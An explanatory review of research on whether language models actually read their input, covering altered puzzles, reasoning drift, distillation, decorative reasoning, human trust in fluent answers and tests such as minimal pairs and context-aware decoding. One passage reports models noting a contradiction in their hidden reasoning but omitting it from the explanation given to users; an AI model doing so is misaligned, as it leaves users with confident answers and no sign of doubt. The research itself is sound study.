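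The mathematics results are less reliable because some of the answer keys are wrong. Of six sample problems in the paper, two have an incorrect answer and another has no answer. One asks for the solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, and the key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. A model that checked its solutions would answer only 3 and be marked wrong. Six samples can't show how common such errors are, but the errors could make careful reasoning look worse than it is.

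### How the models go wrong

Jang and colleagues describe three patterns in reasoning that goes wrong. In "Interpretation Overload", the model generates many readings of a plain statement and may switch between them. For example, in the rabbit puzzle from the first section, the model reinterpreted "permanently infertile" as temporarily infertile.

In "Input Distrust", the model decides that the prompt contains a typo or a translation error, as in the puzzle with a notice saying it wasn't the Tower of Hanoi. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives another example, in which a model suspects that a problem has a typo and should say that B and D are distinct.

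"Partial Instruction Attention" means that a model uses some of the conditions, usually the later or more prominent ones, and neglects others. In one altered AIME problem, z is a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number of modulus 4. In a simpler case from Lee and colleagues, Alice knows that the one card to be revealed is red and has to guess its colour, so she'll be right once. The model reverts to a full deck of 52 cards and solves that problem instead.

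A trace can show more than one of these patterns. They describe what the model wrote, which may not be what caused the wrong answer.

Jang and colleagues tested whether some errors came from the model correcting supposed typos. They told Qwen3-32B that the problem had no typos and that it should follow the instructions as given. The best of three wordings of this message raised its overall accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 43%, so such corrections may explain some of the failures, though most of the answers were still wrong.

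### Drifting back to the old solution

The study also measures how far the reasoning strays towards the original problem. A program splits the reasoning into paragraphs and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then checks whether the paragraph is closer to the solution of the original problem or to the solution of the altered one. The contamination ratio is the share of paragraphs closer to the original:

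contamination = paragraphs closer to the original solution / all paragraphs

If 12 of 20 paragraphs are closer to the original solution, the contamination ratio is 60%. Accuracy changed little up to a ratio of about 40% and fell steeply above that. In wrong answers from reasoning models, contamination grew as the reasoning went on. This fits the idea that once a model starts following the familiar solution, it keeps following it further.

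A weakness of the measure is that the altered problems often have very short solutions. The solution to the garage problem is little more than the observation that there are empty spaces. Almost any long calculation will resemble the original solution more than this short one, even if it has nothing to do with the original problem. A high ratio may therefore only mean that the model overcomplicated the altered problem.

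If longer reasoning drifts more, stopping it early should help on altered problems. Limiting Qwen3-32B to 2,000 tokens of thinking raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%. A user who doesn't know which kind of problem they have can't choose the right limit. More reasoning also sometimes helps on altered problems. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high increased its accuracy on the altered MATH500 problems from 27% to 39%.

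### Learning to reason from another model

Many small models learn to reason by imitating a larger one, a process called distillation. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how distillation affects reading. They asked models questions about scientific papers, then changed one fact in each paper so that the correct answer changed too. The last column shows how often a model that answered correctly for the original paper gave the same answer after the change.

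| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct on original paper, % | Correct on changed paper, % | Kept the old answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 |
| Correct answers only | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 |
| The larger model's reasoning | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 |

In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answers while a larger model guides its word choices. Each method that raised accuracy on the original papers lowered it on the changed ones, so anyone who tested only on the originals would have concluded that the model had improved at reading.

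On-policy distillation made the model keep the old answer more often, mainly where it already favoured that answer without the paper, so the model's prior seems to be involved. The increase was about 20 points where that preference was strongest and 5 where it was weakest. Distillation also made the model less likely to decline to answer after the researchers deleted the passage it needed.

But learning to reason doesn't have to cause this problem. When Xu and colleagues showed the larger model which passage was decisive, the small model, which never received this hint itself, kept the old answer only 14.8% of the time and got 60.6% of the original questions right. Reasoning models can also follow a text well when told to. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), eight models, some of them reasoning models, were told to answer only from a document that contradicted what they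 knew, and they did so 95% to 99% of the time.

### Does a written chain show that the model used the input?

If a model's chain of reasoning quotes the decisive detail, the model has picked up that detail, but its answer may not depend on it, because a model can also write reasons for an answer it would have given anyway. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions about what people believe or intend, models often work backwards from the options.

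In a March 2026 preprint, *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty tried to measure this by having 16 models reason step by step, then removing one sentence of the reasoning at a time and asking for the answer again. On 486 medical questions, removing a sentence changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. When GPT-5.4 judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, its answer changed 0.1% of the time. They call such reasoning decorative. By contrast, o4-mini's answer about a review changed 88% of the time, which they attribute to its training by reinforcement learning.

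The low figures don't show that the reasoning had no effect on the answers. The question stayed in the prompt, so a model could work out a deleted step again. Good reasoning is also often redundant. If two sentences each support the answer, deleting either one leaves the other. Basu and Chakraborty reject this explanation for GPT-5.4, arguing that it would take at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning, but two are enough.

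The high figures for o4-mini look like the result of a technical fault. When the researchers gave the model the review and a single sentence of its reasoning, it returned its original answer only 1.6% of the time, though guessing between the two possible answers would have matched about half the time. Most likely, the program that extracted answers often failed to find one in the reply. If it counted those failures as changed answers, the 88% is inflated too. The researchers had already found one such fault in how the program read Claude's answers about news topics, and correcting it cut the share that changed from 73% to 3.5%.

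Basu and Chakraborty share the raw responses only on request, and they reached some of the models through resellers, so outsiders can't easily check the numbers. The claim that reinforcement learning makes models use their reasoning shouldn't rest on this study. Even with perfect data, the method would test whether the answer depends on the written steps, not whether it depends on the prompt. To test dependence on the prompt, researchers have to change the prompt, as Xu and colleagues did.

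### Noticing a detail and then dropping it

Results on the ReasoningTrap puzzles suggest that thinking can reduce one kind of failure while increasing another. In 100 attempts with thinking off, Qwen3-32B failed to register the condition about 16 times, and registered it but answered wrongly about 22 times. With thinking on, those numbers were about 4 and 59. Some of the 59 may be ordinary mistakes made later on, but most are probably overrides, because there isn't much else to get wrong in a puzzle about a garage with free spaces.

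Senthil Kumar found something similar with explicit instructions. For instructions that require planning, how relevant the reasoning was to the instruction hardly predicted whether the answer followed it (a correlation of 0.02). The reasoning was most relevant in cases that passed with thinking off but failed with it on. The relevance scores came from a model trained to rank search results, which can't distinguish a sensible discussion of an instruction from a confused one.

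Thinking doesn't always help a model notice a problem. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested whether models give less weight to a source whose statistics are impossible. Three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3-32B gave it almost exactly as much weight as a source with valid statistics, whether thinking was on or off.

So the case for reasoning is strongest when a model has to work out what a detail implies, as with the car wash, and weakest when the prompt closely resembles a problem with a well-known solution. Even then, results vary by model. Reasoning models had some of the best scores on the trivial versions of famous puzzles, and thinking didn't lower Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on ReasoningTrap. The models whose scores fell most date from 2025. The newer riddle study can't show whether their successors do better, because Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without extended reasoning.

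A model may also notice a problem and leave it out of its reply. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user, while Claude mentioned it more often in the explanation. Chat apps often hide the reasoning by default, so a user may get a confident answer with no sign that the model had found a reason to doubt it.

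## Why do readers miss that the input went unread?

Readers often can't tell from the answer that the input went unread. If a user's parcel did come late, a model that writes a late-delivery letter for every parcel complaint produces the same letter as a model that relied on the word "late" in the complaint. Even a careful reader couldn't tell which model wrote it. The imagined X-ray reports described earlier look just as real, and the one that found no acute abnormality would have been right for most healthy people.

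Users could notice a wrong answer by comparing it with the prompt. They often don't, partly because of the answers themselves and partly because of how people read.

### Right 95 times out of 100

As an invented example, suppose that 95 of every 100 requests are ordinary, and that an unusual detail changes the correct answer in the other five. A model that always ignores the detail still gets 95 right. Its user has about a 51% chance (0.95¹³) of making 13 requests in a row without seeing the failure, and will reasonably start to trust the model.

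A long run of right answers is weaker evidence of careful reading than it seems. Suppose the user thinks the model is equally likely to be the careless one or a careful one that gets everything right. The careless model has a 36% chance of answering 20 random requests correctly (0.95²⁰), so 20 right answers make the odds only about 2.8 to 1 that the model is the careful one. In this simplified example, one right answer to an unusual request would be enough to show that it is.

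The errors also affect only certain users, such as those whose parcels came early. In a survey, 95% of users would say they were satisfied, and the other 5% would complain of problems that no one they know has had.

With a nearly perfect AI, people who accept every answer are right most of the time, so they look as if they were judging each answer well. Researchers who study trust have to work around this. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately made half the AI's answers wrong in their experiment for *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*.

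Whether readers check an answer may also depend on how much they already trust chatbots. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people kept relying on a chatbot's answers even though they could also search the web. Whether they checked depended mainly on attitudes such as prior trust in chatbots, rather than on properties of the answer. Some people checked regardless, while others trusted the chatbot by default. A reader who trusts by default would presumably treat the unusual request like the 95 others.

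### Names, numbers and format

The letter about the early parcel could give the user's name and order number, mention the empty house and the rain, keep to the requested 150 words, and still complain that the parcel came late. It would look like a letter about this user's parcel because most of its details would be correct.

A model can copy those details without understanding what they imply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, copied the boat's new 300 kg limit correctly and then planned five unnecessary crossings.

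Repetition shows that the copied words reached the model, but not that an attachment did. A model can take an essay's title from the user's message and invent the rest. Stating something that follows from a detail, but that the user didn't write, is better evidence that the model used the detail. For example, a letter about the early parcel might point out that the user had arranged to be at home on the agreed day. This could be a lucky guess, but a model that assumed the parcel was late would be much less likely to write it.

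It isn't clear how much personal details increase people's trust. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested AI replies that varied in warmth and in how closely they fitted the user's situation. In each version, 38% to 44% of participants had switched from approving an expert's view to rejecting it after the conversation. The narrow range suggests that the AI's influence didn't depend much on either feature. People who knew more about AI relied on it slightly more.

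### Fluency and adequacy

Translation researchers met a similar problem long before chatbots. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1993 evaluation that scored fluency and adequacy separately. Fluency is how well formed the translation is in the new language, and adequacy is how much of the original's meaning it contains. Someone who can't read the original can judge fluency but has no direct way to judge adequacy.

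To find out how fluency and accuracy affect trust, Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed people five machine translations of news passages and asked after each one how much they trusted the system. Everyone saw the same three good translations first. For the fourth, 29 people saw another good one, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that read well but had the wrong meaning. Everyone then saw the same good fifth translation.

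After the clumsy translation, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, though it recovered with the next good translation. After the misleading translation, it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. More surprisingly, people's trust in the misleading translation didn't fall after they saw a human translation of the same passage. It averaged 3.00 before and 3.11 after.

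This pilot used only one example of each error, and 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate drop in trust. Martindale and Carpuat also didn't check whether people understood that the human translation contradicted the machine's. Half of the people who had understood all the other translations got the question about the clumsy translation's meaning wrong, so they had a better reason than its style to trust it less.

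The museum study by Xiao and colleagues was larger, with 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read a fictional Spanish speaker's messages in Spanish and in English translation, then chose which of two pictures showed where she had been. In one message, she wrote in Spanish that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages. The translation began "Write letters and signs", which pointed people towards a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

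Visitors with good Spanish noticed both kinds of error. Those with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the wrong meanings, and those with none noticed neither. The last result is odd, because English speakers had spotted the clumsy sentences in an earlier trial. Only 63 visitors spoke no Spanish, and they were divided among three versions of the task, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Many of these visitors relied on the translation without assuming it was correct, because they didn't know how else to decide. The visitors learned after each choice whether it was right, and bad experiences made them reconsider using the system. Chatbot users seldom get such feedback.

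A chatbot user is sometimes better able to notice the problem than a visitor who speaks no Spanish. The user who wrote the request about the parcel knows when the parcel came and can check the reply against that. But someone who uploads a long contract to avoid reading it can judge only how well the summary is written.

Showing readers the original doesn't fully solve this problem. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people a text beside one of two translations. A language model had written one version to be easy to read, and the researchers had revised the other to keep more of the original. People rated the more faithful version higher for simple stories, but their ratings didn't reliably differ for difficult literary and philosophical prose. A single rating of overall quality can't show whether they failed to notice what was missing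 or noticed it and liked the easier version anyway.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

Chatbots usually explain their answers, and people seem to find long explanations reassuring whether or not the answer is right. The best-known evidence comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, in which Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 301 people 40 questions each, with answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

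One study had people rate their confidence in language models' answers, then measured how often a random right answer got a higher rating than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations didn't convey.

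In a second experiment, the researchers varied the answer's length and tone. The answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Longer explanations raised people's confidence at each step but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People given the long explanations scored 0.54 on this, compared with 0.57 for those given no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance.

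People trusted answers much less when the model wrote that it wasn't sure. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. According to the research review in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), phrases like "I'm not sure" also make people more likely to check. This seems to conflict with the finding that checking depends on the user and not on the answer, but an open admission of doubt may be a much stronger signal than the differences between confident answers.

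People also overestimated how often the models were right, but this is less damning because the researchers had chosen questions to cover the models' whole range of confidence. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, and someone used to easier questions would expect it to do better.

Palod and colleagues tested different kinds of explanation on 125 people who had finished high school. Each person judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. The problems were too hard for most participants to check the answers themselves.

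| Shown with the answer | Accepted the answer when it was right, % | Accepted the answer when it was wrong, % | Found the explanation helpful, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | – |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 83.0 |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 | 56.5 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 | 64.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 72.4 |

They conclude that the reasoning and the one-sided argument persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures only partly support this. R1's full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which is what a useful explanation should do. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, the other differences in acceptance of those answers are too small to distinguish from chance.

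The last column is more relevant to whether people can tell that an input went unread. It shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said this far more often about the one-sided argument, which a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written afterwards to defend R1's answer, than about the reasoning R1 had actually produced. This suggests that a tidy explanation of an X-ray the model never received would also easily convince people.

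Other experiments mostly agree that material added to an answer can raise trust more than it should. According to Palod and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that citations can increase trust even when they don't support the answer well. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who got a model's explanation along with the source document accepted more answers than people who got only the document, though they didn't trust the explanation any more than the document. People also attribute more confidence to an AI than to a person who gives the same response, according to an experiment by Colombatto and Fleming described in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*.

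Most of these experiments test whether people can spot a wrong answer to a factual question, not whether they notice that a model ignored part of their prompt. The second task may be easier when the user knows the prompt well.

### How many animals did Moses take on the Ark?

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", even though most of them know that it was Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and it looks a lot like a model's answer to an altered riddle. When Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, they warned people that some questions might be faulty. People who knew the relevant facts still answered 52.3% of the faulty questions as if nothing were wrong.

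Perhaps people who answer a question containing a wrong name notice the error and politely answer the question that the researcher must have meant. The same defence came up for models that "correct" an altered riddle. To test this explanation in people, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, ran four experiments with a total of 914 participants. Each person got 40 trivia questions, half with a swapped name or term, and could always mark a question as having no answer. In the first two experiments, people answered 49% and 53% of the swapped questions as if nothing had been changed. Leaving out questions whose facts people didn't know hardly changed the result.

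Paying people for right answers didn't help much either. In the last two experiments, some people could earn up to €12 for right answers and lost money for wrong ones. On average they gave the usual answer to 7.8 of the 20 swapped questions, compared with 8.9 for people without the incentive. They mostly skipped more questions, and didn't give more right answers overall. So politeness and laziness can't explain most of the illusion.

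Speckmann and Unkelbach favour an explanation called partial matching, in which people compare only some of the question with what they remember and answer once enough of it fits. Moses fits quite well because, like Noah, he is a major figure from the Old Testament. When Erickson and Mattson used Nixon instead, the illusion disappeared. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* similarly describes readers as settling for a "good enough" understanding of the sentence.

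The same habit would make it hard to notice that a model has answered a similar but different problem, because nearly everything in the answer matches the question. In the car wash example, walking 50 metres is quick and does save fuel. More than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's survey chose "walk", and they would be unlikely to object to a model that gave the same answer.

The experiments tested how people read questions, not how they check answers, so this is an extrapolation. People also know their own affairs better than they know Genesis, so someone whose parcel came early will probably notice the word "late" in the first line of the letter. The same person may well miss a swapped name on page three of a summary.

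If people and models tend to miss the same details, a human check catches fewer errors than you might expect. Suppose a model overlooks half of all swapped details, and a person checking its answers also overlooks half. A quarter of the swapped details get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, but as many as half could if the same familiar-looking cases fool both. Using a second model as the checker doesn't automatically solve this, because it can be misled too, as the grader in the car-wash study was.

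### Is it a mistake to trust fluent answers?

Fluency often goes with quality, so it usually doesn't mislead readers. Martindale and Carpuat found that only 434 of 43,911 passages from a 2016 translation competition, or about 1%, were both fluent and misleading. Scores for fluency and adequacy were so closely related that the next year's organisers measured only adequacy. A reader who trusted the fluent translations and doubted the clumsy ones would have done well.

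That rule is less useful now, because recent models write nearly everything fluently. Mao and colleagues point out that fluency is a poor guide to which of several fluent texts is accurate. Speckmann and Unkelbach review earlier research in which harder-to-read text weakened the Moses illusion, so fluency itself may make mistakes a little easier to miss.

But general distrust isn't a good replacement. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people gave their own answer after seeing the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. In *The Decision to Verify*, consulting other AI sources was associated with higher accuracy, but searching the web was not.

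Checking also takes time. If each answer takes five minutes to check, checking all 100 answers in the earlier example takes 500 minutes and catches five errors, or 100 minutes per error. That is worth doing for the dose of a medicine but not for a complaint about a parcel. If all five errors are in the answers to the ten unusual requests, a user who checks only those ten spends ten minutes per error. But this only works for people who know what is unusual about their case. The person with the early parcel does, but a patient with an unusual scan may not.

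## How can one test whether the input was used, and what helps?

The most reliable test is to change a detail that ought to change the answer, then ask again. Quicker tests will catch a failed upload, but a model can pass them and still ignore the detail that matters. Remedies need the same kind of test, including on prompts with nothing wrong in them, because an instruction that makes a model object more often can seem to improve its reading if every test prompt contains an error.

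### Four ways to check

Suppose a tenant uploads a long lease and asks how much notice she has to give before moving out. The model answers two months, which is a common notice period. (The lease is invented.)

She could ask the model to restate what the lease covers. A wrong restatement would reveal a problem with little effort, but a correct one is weak evidence that the model used the lease. A model can describe a typical lease without having received hers, and it can copy a detail and then ignore it, as in the boat puzzle. Asking whether it has read the lease is even less informative, as Guinzburg's exchange with ChatGPT suggests.

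A better check is to ask for something that appears only in the lease, such as the first word on page 31. The detail has to be hard to guess, and she has to check the answer against the lease herself. Gemini 3 Pro's Texas licence plate would have satisfied anyone who didn't compare it with the photo. Someone testing software for many users can plant a random four-digit code in a document, which a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing. But a correct code shows only that the part of the document containing it reached the model. Programs that extract text sometimes skip footnotes and text boxes, so those need codes too. A model can also find the code and still not use the notice clause.

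The tenant can also ask the same question in a new conversation without the lease. If the answer changes, the lease had some effect. If it is two months again, either the lease had no effect or it also says two months. Li and colleagues ran similar tests on the car-wash question. Hiding, neutralising or contradicting the distance moved all seven models towards driving. Changing the goal, which is what makes driving necessary, had smaller effects in varying directions.

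The strongest check is to edit the notice clause. Suppose it does say two months, and she changes it to five. If the model still answers two months, its first answer was right but didn't depend on the clause. She should also change something irrelevant, such as the landlord's name, to see whether the answer stays the same. She should run each version more than once, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

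She has to find the clause before she can edit it, and by then she no longer needs the model. So this check makes most sense for someone who plans to use a model on hundreds of leases and wants to know beforehand whether its answers depend on the text.

### Scoring 50 pairs

Suppose that person builds 50 minimal pairs and gets these results, which are also invented.

| | Edited version right | Edited version wrong | Total |
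|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| Original wrong | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

Accuracy on the originals is 94%. The model got both versions right in only 31 pairs, or 62%. The second figure is the better measure of reading, because a model that gave the usual answer every time would score zero on it. (Selectivity, the measure from the car-wash study, makes a similar comparison for recommended actions.)

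The wrong answers show how the model failed. If 14 of the 17 wrong answers to edited versions are the correct answers to the originals, the model is mostly answering the original problems. Ordinary mistakes would be more varied. In the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues, nearly all the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. People's errors on the unaltered riddles were more varied, and 57.6% came from taking the riddle literally.

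This analysis needs questions with enough possible answers. On a yes/no question, every wrong answer to the edited version matches the correct answer to the original, whatever caused the error. With four options, about a third of ordinary errors, or roughly six of the 17, would match by chance. Malek and colleagues told their puzzle writers to prefer questions with yes/no or whole-number answers because they are easy to grade, but only the whole-number questions help identify substitution.

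Fifty pairs also give only a rough estimate. A score of 62% is compatible with a true rate between about 48% and 74%, so a ten-point difference between two models may be due to chance.

The choice of edits also affects the result. For *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 17 people collect simple problems and alter them. They didn't let them change only the numbers, since models cope well with new numbers. One original asks when two cars that start 300 km apart and drive towards each other will meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. Across 158 such pairs, models scored an average of 52 points lower on the altered versions. The researchers had chosen originals that leading models could already solve, which leaves more room for a drop.

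### Which part of the input did the answer depend on?

Editing tests one detail at a time, and the tester has to know which detail to edit. Attribution methods estimate how much every part of the input affected an answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this by deleting random sets of sentences from the supplied text and recording how probable the model's original reply is each time. They then fit a simple formula to the results:

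log-odds of the original reply ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vⱼ is 1 if sentence j is kept and 0 if it is deleted, and the weight wⱼ estimates how much that sentence raised the log-odds. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For a reply about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to estimate the weights for a text of 98 sentences.

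Deleting one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs, and it can miss information that appears twice. Suppose the lease gives the notice period in two places, and the log-odds of the reply are 3 if at least one remains and −3 if both are gone. Deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so both would look irrelevant. With random deletions, the log-odds average 3 when the first sentence stays in and 0 when it is deleted, so it gets a weight of about 3, and so does the second. The formula isn't exact, since it predicts log-odds of 4.5 with both sentences in place, when the true figure is 3.

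A weight can also be negative. In the parcel example, the model wrote a late-delivery letter 70% of the time, although the user had written "early". If deleting that detail raised the figure to 98%, the detail would get a weight of about −3, a sign that the letter contradicted it. Someone who looked only at the highest-scoring sentences would miss this.

These weights measure influence, so a large one doesn't show that the model interpreted the sentence correctly. The method also needs many extra runs and access to the model's probabilities, which ordinary chat users don't have. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to reduce the number of runs by training a formula that can be reused across prompts. The paper also notes that using attention weights directly works well for some models and very badly for others.

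Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used their scores to select the most relevant sentences and had the model answer again from those alone, which improved its results on several question-answering benchmarks. This should help when irrelevant text is distracting the model. But if the model wrongly ignored the decisive sentence, that sentence may get a low score and be removed.

### Asking for quotations first

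A simpler precaution is to have the model quote the relevant passages before it answers. A program can then check whether each quotation appears in the document, which would have exposed the ones ChatGPT invented and attributed to Guinzburg's essays. Quoting also puts the decisive words close to the answer. It adds a little text and works with any model.

But a genuine quotation doesn't show that the answer came from the quoted text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between text that caused a statement and text that supports it. A model may answer from memory and find a supporting quotation afterwards. It may also misread a clause and give a wrong answer that nothing in the prompt supports, even though the clause caused the mistake.

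Asking for the quotation before the answer makes it harder for the model to look for support afterwards, but the model can still quote "five months" and answer "two". The clearest benefit of quoting is that the tenant could then see the contradiction without searching the lease. Testing whether it also makes answers more accurate would require running minimal pairs with and without the instruction.

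### Repeating the prompt

When a model processes a prompt, each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. If a list comes before the question about it, the model processes the list without drawing on the question. Sending the whole prompt twice gets around this, because every token in the second copy can draw on all of the first.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repeating the prompt on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When the models didn't reason step by step, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and significantly reduced it in none. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between gains and losses. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the improvement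 doesn't come from length.

The largest gains came on two tasks that the researchers designed to show the method's usefulness. In one, the model has to give the 25th name from a list of 50. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. These two tasks account for 14 of the 70 tests, so at least 33 of the 47 improvements were on standard benchmarks.

Repeating the prompt made little difference when the models reasoned step by step, with five gains, one loss and 22 ties. Leviathan and colleagues expected this because reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt. ("Do reasoning models read more faithfully?" covers reasoning as a remedy.) Repeating only the question may not be enough. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that it neither helped nor harmed on three reading datasets. If the question comes after the text, the model can use the whole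 text when it processes the first copy, so another copy adds little.

Leviathan and colleagues measured no increase in response times, except for Anthropic's models on very long prompts. But Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *PARTREP* that a full second copy of the prompt doubles the memory needed to store the processed prompt and quadruples the attention calculations. On their fairly short test questions, the total calculation needed to process the prompt only about doubled, but the increase would be larger for a long document.

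Their alternative repeats only the 15% of tokens that are hardest to predict from the text before them. They measure this as:

surprise = −log P(token | earlier tokens)

A small added network estimates the surprise early in the processing, so the model doesn't have to process the whole prompt an extra time. On seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 66.9% with the plain prompt, 68.5% with full repetition and 68.3% with partial repetition. On one of these, the general-knowledge test MMLU, full repetition lowered the score from 62.5% to 60.3%, while partial repetition raised it slightly to 63.2%. Partial repetition needed about 59% of the memory that full repetition did.

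None of these benchmarks consists of altered puzzles, where models often fail because of a strong prior rather than a lack of access to the words. It would be interesting to test partial repetition on such puzzles. In the riddle about the cowboy who leaves on Monday, a model that remembers the original should assign "Monday" a low probability, so the method would probably repeat the word that matters. But repeating "Monday" might not be enough to outweigh the memorised answer about the horse.

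It's also unclear how much repeating the prompt helps recent models, because Leviathan and colleagues ran their tests in early 2025. *Copy-Pasting Your Prompt Twice Makes LLMs Smarter*, a post by a software vendor, claims larger gains than expected on 13 newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. The post wrongly lists Llama 3 among the models in the original study, so its results are worth checking independently.

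### Saying that the problem is unusual

If a model answers the familiar version of a problem, an obvious remedy to try is telling it that this one is different. Yan and colleagues told 23 models that the problem was guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow its literal meaning. This raised scores on the altered problems by about 5 points on average, a small part of the 52-point gap.

| Model | Original, % | Original with instruction, % | Altered, % | Altered with instruction, % |
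|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9 | 79.0 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9 | 44.4 | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.1 | 86.6 | 19.4 | 17.3 |

The instruction did not lower o1's score on the original problems, but it lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's by 37 points while raising its score on the altered problems by 11. On a test with only altered problems, Gemini would have appeared to improve. Yan and colleagues found that models given the instruction often became too strict. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, they questioned the definition of fairness and gave no definite answer.

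Mukhopadhyay and colleagues instead gave models prohibitions, such as not to use outside knowledge or make assumptions about missing information. Five small open models gained between 4.7 and 10.1 points on the altered puzzles, and the best reached 56.4%. The new prompts also controlled the format of the answer, so some of the gain may come from answers being easier to grade.

A general warning leaves the model to find the unusual detail. Naming the detail is probably more effective, for example by adding "so I need a letter about early delivery, not late delivery". Llama 4 Scout's large improvement on the car-wash questions came from a clause that stated the actual requirement, while most of the general instructions in the same study did not improve selectivity. Users can only name the detail if they have noticed it.

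A wording that works in a short prompt may also fail in a long one, as the STAR instructions did in the car-wash follow-up. Jo compares this with earlier research in which small formatting changes altered accuracy by as much as 76 points. Anyone relying on an instruction should test it inside the full prompt they will use.

### Giving the document more weight

Developers who can read a model's probabilities have another option, which doesn't depend on how the model takes an instruction. In context-aware decoding, the program runs the model with and without the document and favours words that the document made more likely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, score each possible next word like this:

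score = (1 + α) log p(with the document) − α log p(without it)

The program converts the scores back to probabilities that add up to 1. The number α sets the strength of the adjustment, and α = 0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. At α = 1, each word's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the document, divided by its probability without the document.

Suppose the model gives a remembered answer a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.9 without it, and gives the document's answer 0.4 and 0.1. The calculation is:

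- remembered answer: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4
- document's answer: 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

The remembered answer ends up with 0.4 out of 2.0, or 20%, and the document's answer with 80%. Including the document had already quadrupled the probability of its answer, but the remembered answer was still more likely. With the weaker setting α = 0.5, the remembered answer would get about 38% and the document's answer about 62%.

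Shi and colleagues tested this on two kinds of conflict. In one, the model has to finish a proverb with an unusual word, such as "early" after "Better late than". In the other, it answers questions from a document in which the researchers replaced the true answer with a random one. The table also includes the same kind of question with an unaltered document.

| Model | Proverbs, % correct (normal → adjusted) | Altered document, % following it | Unaltered document, % correct |
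|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 25.8 → 50.6 | 9.6 → 37.7 | 23.8 → 34.0 |
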